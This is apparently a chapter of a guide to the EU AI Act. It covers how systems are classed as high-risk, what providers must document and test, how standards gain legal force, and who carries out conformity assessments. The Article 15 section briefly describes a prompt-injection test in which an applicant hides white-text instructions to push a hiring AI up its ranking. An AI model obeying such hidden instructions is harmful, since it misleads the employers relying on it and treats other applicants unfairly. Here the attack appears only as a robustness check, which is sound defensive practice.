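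Machinery law partly closes the gap by requiring third-party assessment for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Here the AI itself triggers the assessment. Most other product laws in Section A have no such rule.

The Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B, because lawmakers feared that the AI Act and the machinery regulation would overlap. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, on euaiact.com, describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. That is fair if the Commission adopts the new requirements by its deadline, but until then the protection is only promised. Article 6(1) will still determine which AI in machinery the new requirements cover, so the rule on self-evolving behaviour remains important.

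The Commission's duty is weaker for aviation than for machinery. It must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes certain aviation rules, whereas for machinery it must ensure that the requirements are reflected and the protection is consistent. The Omnibus also sets no deadline for cars, trains or ships. These products still face checks under their own laws, including type approval for cars, but those checks do not yet have to cover everything the AI Act requires.

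### Uses listed in Annex III

A system can also become high-risk because of what it is for. Annex III lists particular uses within eight areas, so a system is not high-risk just because someone uses it in a school or a police station. In education, for example, the list includes software that marks exams or watches for cheating, but not software that plans the school timetable.

| Area | On the list | Not on the list |
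|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | Confirming that a person is who they claim to be |
| Credit | Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud |
| Insurance | Pricing life and health insurance for individuals | Pricing car insurance |
| Borders | Recognising people during border checks | Verifying travel documents |
| Elections | Influencing how people vote | Organising a campaign's logistics |

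Whether the check covers a system depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A company that promises employers "the best candidates first" would therefore struggle to argue that its software was not meant for selecting staff.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block either change. If AI caused serious harm in an area outside these eight, such as housing, lawmakers would have to amend the Act to add that area.

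### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes systems that do not materially influence a decision. The Act accepts the exemption if at least one of four conditions applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
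- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Without this rule, almost any scoring tool could pass as preparatory work for a human decision. But an official who sees a "high risk of fraud" label next to a name may look at the file very differently, even if the decision is formally theirs.

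The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, and no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale. The provider must write down its reasoning beforehand, show the document to a national authority on request, and register itself and the system in an EU database. These duties take effect in December 2027, when the rules for Annex III start to apply.

The Omnibus kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must enter. They must still describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on. They no longer have to summarise why the system meets that condition or list the countries where the system is available. The European Union calls registration crucial for public accountability and argues that the shorter form strikes a better balance.

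Providers save very little work, since they must write the full reasoning anyway, and outsiders lose more. A journalist will be able to see that a company calls its recruitment software "preparatory", but not why, because only the authorities can demand the explanation. Entries on policing, migration and border control, and on biometrics used in those fields, go into a section that the public cannot see.

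### Three systems classified

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads 500 applications for a warehouse job and ranks the applicants. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The company could not avoid this classification by arguing that the tool only prepares a decision for a human manager, because the tool profiles people by judging their experience and likely performance.

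Another company's tool only converts CVs into a single layout. It may fall under Annex III because employers use it in recruitment, but it performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. The company can claim the exemption if it documents its reasoning and registers the tool.

A small new feature could change that. If the next version shortened each CV to three lines, it might leave out a qualification that would have earned someone an interview, and the exemption would become doubtful. If it labelled applicants as "strong" or "weak", it would be profiling them, and the company would need to complete the full check.

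The last example is software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The software is a medical device, and because doctors use its results for diagnosis, medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess it. It therefore meets both conditions of the product route and is high-risk. Its provider cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, which applies only to Annex III. A hospital's appointment calendar, by contrast, is neither a medical device nor on the Annex III list.

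### Military use, research and other exclusions

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who makes or operates them. If a private contractor uses a system to analyse drone footage only for an army, that system is outside the Act. If it also sells the software to the police, the Act can apply to that version, because the use is no longer exclusively military. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, which helps to explain why the EU left it out. As a result, some of the most dangerous uses of AI need no check under the Act.

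The Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests on real people in real conditions. A company can try out a high-risk system on actual job applicants before completing the conformity assessment, but it has to follow the Act's rules for such trials, which include a testing plan and normally the participants' informed consent.

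The Omnibus extended these trials to the regulated products in Section A and lets member states allow them for those in Section B. Some people may therefore encounter a high-risk system before its provider has finished the check. The alternative would be to release systems tested only in a laboratory, which could be worse.

The Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI privately. It exempts some systems released under an open-source licence, but never high-risk ones. A volunteer programmer who released a free tool for ranking job applicants could therefore have the same duties as a large company.

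### How many systems are high-risk

There is no reliable count of high-risk systems. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, made an early attempt by reviewing 106 business systems, but could not clearly classify many of them. It worked from drafts of the Act, before lawmakers had settled the exemption for minor tasks and well before the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A sample of 106 also cannot represent all the AI in Europe. The review is better evidence that companies found the draft rules confusing than of how many systems need the check today.

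The EU database should eventually give a better picture, because it will contain both high-risk systems from Annex III and those whose providers claim the exemption. If exempt systems vastly outnumbered high-risk ones in recruitment, for example, authorities would have good reason to inspect some of the claims. But the database will not cover AI that is high-risk only because of the product it is part of, or systems that their providers wrongly believe fall outside Annex III.

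Guidance from the European Commission could reduce such mistakes. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared only on 19 May. The draft covers general principles, regulated products and Annex III. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

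The guidelines will not be binding. In its part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. A provider that disagrees can defend its own reading in court, but the risk is considerable because, if it loses, it may already have sold the system for years without the required assessment.

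## What a provider must show and how standards define it

To pass the conformity assessment, a provider must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, run the quality management system described in Article 17, and collect the evidence in a technical file. The articles describe at length what the provider must examine but contain very few numbers. European technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, but so far only the one on quality management has legal effect.

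### The requirements, applied to a hiring tool

Under Article 9, a company whose tool reads 500 applications for a warehouse job and ranks the applicants must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this for as long as the tool is in use. These include risks from misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. For example, even if the instructions tell managers to look at every application, the company should expect some to read only the top ten. It must first try to remove a risk by changing the design, and only then rely on safeguards, instructions and training. Its file must contain a list of the risks, the measure taken against each, the test results, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

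Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Suppose the company trained its tool on ten years of hiring decisions by three German warehouse firms. Those decisions may be a poor guide to applicants in Portugal, and the managers who made them may have preferred young men. In the file, the company must explain where the data came from, why the firms originally collected it, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what is missing. A good score on applications the tool has already seen would prove little. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, as Osborne Clarke's text shows, so the company also needs separate data for the final test.

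Article 11 requires the company to complete the file before the tool goes on sale and then keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the file's contents, which include the tool's purpose, its main design choices and trade-offs, any pre-trained model from another developer, test reports signed by the people responsible, and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The company must also list the harmonised standards it followed, or describe what it did instead. It must keep the file for ten years after the tool enters the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

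The tool must also automatically log events during use, and the file describes how this logging works. Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A sensible log for a hiring tool would show which version ranked an applicant, what information it used, and whether a manager changed the result. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an applicant who complains after eight months may find the record gone, unless another law required the company to keep it longer.

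Under Article 13, the instructions to the employer must give the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also help the employer interpret the output. If the tool often misjudges foreign qualifications, the employer should learn this from the instructions.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. A manager must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard or reverse a ranking, and stop the tool. The file must include an assessment of which oversight measures are needed. A trial in which the company planted some obviously wrong rankings and counted how many the managers corrected would be much stronger evidence than a screenshot of an "override" button.

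Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The company might compare the rankings with those of experienced recruiters, but that would measure agreement with people who can be wrong. Robustness is easier to test, for example by checking that the same CV gets much the same score as a PDF and as a web form. For cybersecurity, the company could check whether an applicant can move up the list by hiding an instruction to the AI in white text on a white page. The company records the measures, the results and the attacks tried in the file. If the tool keeps learning from employers' choices, the company must also deal with feedback loops, because the tool's rankings have influenced those choices.

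The quality management system in Article 17 concerns the company more than the tool. It consists of written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and contact with authorities, and it sets out which managers and staff are responsible. For example, a procedure might bar a programmer from releasing a new version until someone has repeated the bias test. Small companies can have simpler systems, but they must still provide the same level of protection.

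### A bias test with no pass mark

Suppose the company tests its tool on applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the tool shortlists 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool shortlists:

men: 30/100 = 0.30

women: 18/100 = 0.18

ratio: 0.18/0.30 = 0.6

Women are therefore 60% as likely as men to reach the shortlist, a ratio of 0.6. Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them, but it sets no minimum for this ratio. Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance, but the company chooses them. With the same result of 0.6, a company that chose a minimum of 0.8 would fail its own test and a competitor that chose 0.5 would pass.

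US federal agencies adopted the figure of 0.8 in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. EU equality law has no such figure. A court asks whether an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it.

The size of the test matters too. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.36 to 1.0, so chance could account for much of the gap. If the company tested 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.51 and 0.71. The Act does not set a sample size, so a company that wanted to call its result inconclusive would have a reason to keep the test small.

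A different measure could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a panel of recruiters considered 50 of the men and 30 of the women suitable, and all the shortlisted candidates were among them. The tool then shortlisted 30 of the 50 suitable men and 18 of the 30 suitable women, or 60% of each group, so by this measure it treats suitable men and women alike. But if the recruiters underrated women, this measure would not reveal the bias the company is looking for.

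The company may find that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which more women than men have. It could remove that factor and test again. If the new version shortlisted 28 men and 23 women, the ratio would rise to 0.82. Adding points to every woman's score would be riskier, because that might be unlawful discrimination.

To run the test, the company has to know each applicant's sex. Data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin but not to data on sex, so a test for ethnic bias is legally harder. The AI Act lets providers use specially protected data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a.

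Under internal control, the company is the first to decide whether 0.82 is good enough. A market surveillance authority or a court may disagree later, but by then the tool may have ranked hundreds of thousands of people.

### How a standard gains legal force

Harmonised standards are supposed to narrow this kind of discretion. The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved the deadline to August 2026.

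A draft goes out for public consultation, called an enquiry, and normally to a formal vote by the national bodies. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's second request, a high-risk system that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system, but it must start from the assumption that the provider has complied. A standard that the Commission hasn't cited doesn't create this presumption.

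The presumption means that if the standard on bias set a minimum ratio of 0.8, most providers would probably treat 0.8 as the law. If the standard instead told providers to choose a suitable measure and justify it, the problem would remain roughly as it is now. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it will use for assessing standards. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Those criteria favour a definite method, though not necessarily a single pass mark.

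The fallback is a common specification, a set of technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Article 41 allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and no suitable standard is about to be cited. One of the listed grounds is that a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Following a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow it must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

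In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications at that stage. It preferred to wait for the standards and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

### Which standards are ready

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the first to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. It applies to providers in any sector. A company can follow every procedure in a quality management standard and still have no agreed way to decide whether a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

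For the other standards, the table gives the stages listed in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a 10 July overview by Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited; applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
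| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished; comments under review before a new vote |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Consultation until 16 July 2026 |

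The overview has no separate entry for human oversight or for information to deployers. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*).

The quality management standard took roughly a year to go from the start of consultation to legal effect. If the bias standard went out for consultation in September 2026 and moved at the same speed, providers could rely on it from about September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. Even with the postponement, they would have little time to redesign a tool that failed to meet the standard.

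CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if its consultation goes well. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next version. EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway. But if the bias standard skipped the vote, a serious flaw that an equality group found during the consultation might stay in the standard for years until the revision.

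### Who should decide what counts as fair

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the real rule-making to take place in the standards bodies, which are private, have little experience with fundamental rights and are hard for consumer groups to influence. The selection-rate example supports their criticism. Whether women may be 60% or 80% as likely as men to get an interview is partly a statistical question but mostly a question about how much inequality is tolerable, which engineers have no special authority to answer. The objection is much weaker for technical details such as the format of a log file.

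In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings are made public.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The figure comes from a questionnaire circulated in March 2025 by the committee's task group on inclusiveness. It is not very strong evidence, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission adds, reasonably, that the work needs people who know how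 companies build AI.

Defenders of the system say that the law still takes precedence. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and some evidence suggests that its reviews are more than a formality. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet Article 17. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their definitions of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

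These controls work best when the Act gives the Commission something to compare the standard with, so the drafters have the most freedom where the Act is vaguest. The Commission can easily see if a standard has left out human oversight, but it would find it harder to reject a ratio of 0.7, because the Act sets no ratio. The Commission also says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal requirements.

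Most companies will probably follow the standards, so the further defence that they are voluntary is little comfort to job applicants, who don't get to choose. The hiring company may ignore the standards and prove compliance in its own way, but it then loses the presumption of conformity, has to explain its methods in detail and risks a dispute with the authorities. For biometric systems, the choice also affects whether a notified body must be involved. The Commission itself says that companies use harmonised standards because they want legal certainty.

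Some civil society groups help develop the standards. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, which limits the influence of the largest technology companies, although it too represents businesses. On average, the EU pays about €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions for all their work on standards, including AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

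Common specifications would put a public institution in charge of the text, but they would not automatically be more open. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's national trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends them only in exceptional cases and calls for clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy. If the Commission wrote a pass mark for bias in private, it would invite much the same criticism as JTC 21.

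The secrecy is harder to defend than the use of outside experts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are different because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. So the public could read a finished rule on bias without learning who had argued for a lower threshold. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants should not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

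In a letter to the Commission's president, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court has not decided whether the public interest extends to these working documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness. On 27 November, she called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

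The Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the law would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and let other standards organisations contribute. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) adds that the proposal contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the member states must still agree to it, and JTC 21 may finish most of its AI standards under the old rules.

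## Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider must assess the system itself. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied European standards, and AI in regulated products goes through the product's own assessment. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrote the rules for products, so older guides to that part of the article are out of date.

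| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Outside audits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The provider | No |
| Biometrics, with standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only if it chose a notified body |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | Yes |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Usually the notified body for the product | Yes, if a notified body takes part |

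### Internal control for a hiring tool

The company that sells the tool for ranking warehouse applicants cannot choose its assessment procedure. Article 43(2) requires internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics. The company may pay a consultant to review its work, but the consultant's opinion has no special status under the Act.

Annex VI sets out the company's checks in four short points. It does not specify who in the company must carry them out, so the engineer who built the tool may also assess it. It also does not require a separate assessment report or a repeat assessment after a few years.

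The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the declaration must identify the tool, list the standards used, and state that the company issues it under its sole responsibility. Because the tool handles personal data, the company must also declare that it complies with data protection law. The person who signs gives their name and position. The company keeps the declaration for ten years and translates it into a language that the authorities in each country where the tool is sold can easily understand.

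The company then adds the CE marking. For software, this is a digital mark that users can easily reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so an employer who sees no number can tell that the company assessed the tool itself.

Finally, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database. It can then start selling without waiting for an authority to reply. A city council that uses the tool to hire gardeners also has to register, but a private warehouse that buys it does not.

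### A notified body for face recognition

A company that sells face recognition to football stadiums to spot banned fans may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. If these don't exist, or it has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body need only assess the restricted part.

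Because the Commission has so far cited only the standard on quality management, a company that had to complete the procedure today would need a notified body to assess its face recognition software. Once standards with legal force cover all the requirements, the company could assess the software itself. Outside assessment of biometrics may therefore become less common as the rules become clearer.

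The company chooses a notified body and declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient body.

The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. Where relevant, the company must give it full access to the data used for training and testing. The notified body can demand more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the company's. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

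A simple calculation shows why an outsider might want more evidence. Imagine a match with 40,000 visitors, 20 of whom are banned. The software recognises 90% of the banned fans and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

correct alarms: 20 × 0.9 = 18

false alarms: 39,980 × 0.001 ≈ 40

share of alarms that are correct: 18/58 ≈ 31%

The company could truthfully advertise that its software clears 99.9% of ordinary fans, even though more than two-thirds of the people it flags would be innocent. A notified body can ask what the stewards will do with those 40 people and whether most of them belong to one ethnic group. If the file doesn't cover this, the body can require another test. A careful company would ask the same questions unprompted, but under internal control nobody outside the company checks before launch. The Act sets no maximum for false alarms, so the notified body would still have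 to use its judgement.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and can renew it after a reassessment. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons, and the company can appeal. A company whose training data were inadequate must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body also audits the company periodically after certification. It can run further tests and visit the premises where the company develops the software. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the company does not fix it in time, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

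The company then completes the same declaration, marking and registration as the provider of the hiring tool, but adds the details of the notified body and the certificate. It still signs the declaration under its sole responsibility, so it can't pass the blame for a faulty system to the notified body.

### The existing procedure for medical devices and other products

Under medical device law, a notified body normally has to assess software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the Act's requirements to that assessment, so the provider goes through one procedure instead of two. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirms that the Omnibus leaves this combined assessment unchanged.

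The notified body has the same access to data and the same powers to demand tests as in the stadium example. The provider can add the AI Act's quality procedures to the quality system it already runs for medical devices. It then signs one declaration covering both laws, and one CE marking shows compliance with both. The provider does not register the stroke software in the AI Act's database, because the software is high-risk only as a product.

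Some systems fall under both annexes. Software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first is on the Annex III list, and it may also be a medical device. The Omnibus makes clear that the provider then follows the product procedure. A notified body will examine the software if medical device law requires one, although a provider looking only at Annex III would expect to use internal control. The provider must also register the software.

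The toy company whose ride-on car brakes for obstacles can follow toy standards and avoid using a notified body only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, it will need a notified body for the car.

### Product procedures that never checked the company

Most assessment procedures in EU product laws are built from eight modules, labelled A to H. In module B, a notified body examines a product's design, often using a specimen. In module C, the manufacturer makes sure the units it produces match the approved type. In module H, the notified body concentrates on the manufacturer's quality system.

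Jacobs and colleagues tabulated the procedures available for each kind of product in Section A and found that every module applies to some of these products. The closest match to Annex VII is module H1, which combines a quality audit with an examination of the design, but it is available for only a few products, such as lifts and cableways. Modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit of the quality management system.

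This mattered a great deal under the original Article 43(3), which did not add such an audit. A manufacturer that used modules B and C could sell a product with high-risk AI after a notified body had examined the product's type and the AI's technical file, and no outsider had to check whether the manufacturer could notice and correct later faults. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or has opaque workings. Their argument is most convincing for AI that changes after sale. A model that never changes is easier to judge from one inspection, though it may still perform badly when its users or surroundings change.

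The article also criticises the Commission's Omnibus proposal, which would have added the quality audit but dropped the required checks on the technical file. A manufacturer using module H could then have passed because its organisation was sound, without anyone testing the AI. The final law requires both the audit and the checks, which largely solves this problem.

The Omnibus requires an assessment of the quality system for all these products, under rules written for notified bodies. But it also lets some manufacturers that follow all the relevant standards do without a notified body. The text doesn't specify who assesses the quality system in that case, but presumably the manufacturer does.

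### When a change requires a new assessment

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This applies even if the provider is only updating a system that an existing customer already uses. Adapting the hiring tool to select nurses instead of warehouse workers would probably alter its purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in its menu would not alter its purpose or affect compliance.

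A system that keeps learning could need a new assessment every month if every change required one. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file. The file must also describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

For example, the hiring tool might update itself every month using employers' decisions about whom to interview. The company could specify that an update may change the weight the tool gives to experience and qualifications, but may not add new kinds of information. It could also promise to repeat the bias test after each update and to restore the previous version if the selection rate for women fell below 80% of the rate for men. An update that moved the ratio from 82% to 81% would then need no new assessment. The company could no longer rely on its plan if it kept an update that lowered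 the ratio to 70%, and it would need a new assessment if the change affected compliance.

The exemption is sensible, but a provider could abuse it. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes but doesn't limit their size, so a provider could write a plan that allowed any ratio above 0.5. Under internal control, the provider would also be the first to judge whether an update stayed within the plan. A provider with a certificate under Annex VII has less freedom, because it must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The European Commission plans to publish guidelines on substantial modification.

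### How many notified bodies there are

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act is uncertain but probably very small. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported in March 2026 that the testing company DEKRA had announced it was the first organisation officially authorised to assess such systems. The article also describes DEKRA as accredited, which means that a national accreditation body has confirmed its competence. A member state must still designate an accredited organisation and notify the Commission and the other member states before the organisation can work as a notified body.

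Team-NB expects that member states may not begin designating notified bodies for medical devices until early 2027, because designation depends on further EU and national rules. That would leave less than two years for member states to designate the bodies and for the bodies to complete their assessments before the duties begin in August 2028. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for these devices. It had already warned that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" AI regulation, according to Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*.

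Team-NB's members would benefit from a quick and simple designation process, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. But the Commission found a similar problem when it consulted companies and other groups. Its Omnibus proposal, in a Council of the EU document, lists delays in designating assessment bodies among the difficulties that could jeopardise the Act.

To speed up the process, the Omnibus lets an organisation submit one application to work under both a product law and the AI Act, where that product law provides for it. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may also assess high-risk AI for the time being, if authorities have checked them against certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

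This temporary permission may end too early. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the duties for products begin. A notified body still waiting for designation might then be unable to issue certificates when manufacturers need them. However, the article itself sets a deadline only for applying, so a court might decide that a notified body can continue while it waits.

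Even if there are many notified bodies overall, there could be too few for some kinds of AI, because each designation covers only certain kinds. To assess the stadium software, a notified body needs a designation for remote biometric identification, and it may also need one for systems that process images. A separate code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The standards of competence are less of a worry, since Jacobs and colleagues found that the usual accreditation standards, with some additional requirements, suit the assessment of both AI systems and the companies behind them. Finding enough people who meet those standards will be harder.

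### When a public authority must agree first

The AI Act requires a public authority's agreement in only a few cases. Cars and aircraft also need approval, but under their own laws.

| Case | Who must agree | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, when Annex VII applies | A market surveillance authority acting as notified body | The system |
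| Tests in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox | A market surveillance authority or, for some products, the authority for that sector | The test |
| Emergency use before the assessment is complete | A market surveillance authority | Temporary sale or use in one country |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | A judge or an independent authority | Each use |

The rule on police and migration systems covers only biometric systems. Software that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend goes through internal control, even though the police use it. Once standards cover all the requirements, a provider of face recognition for the police could also choose internal control and sell the system without any authority's approval.

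A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. The authority has to approve the plan, but it normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Where a member state allows such tests for cars, machinery and other products in Section B, the company and the authority must agree on a plan. Approval of a test doesn't allow the company to sell the system.

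In an emergency, Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a system for a limited period before its assessment is finished. The authority can do this to protect people's lives, public security, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. For example, if a storm disabled a region's emergency call centre, the authority could authorise software that sorts calls by urgency. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the company must complete the normal assessment without undue delay.

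Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. In very urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation if they request it during or soon after use. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results. Oddly, a public authority has to judge compliance before an emergency sale but not before an ordinary sale of the same software. Products in Section A follow the emergency rules in their own laws.

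Police who want to use live face recognition need a judge's permission and a national law that allows such use. They must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system. The judge must be satisfied that the particular use is necessary and proportionate, and must consider how long it lasts and the area it covers. If the judge refuses permission for an urgent use that has already begun, the police must stop and delete all the data. They cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on a match.

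### Whether the Commission can assess systems itself

The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessments that some high-risk AI systems need before sale, but notified bodies will carry them out. This responsibility covers the systems that the office supervises under Article 75. The office has exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

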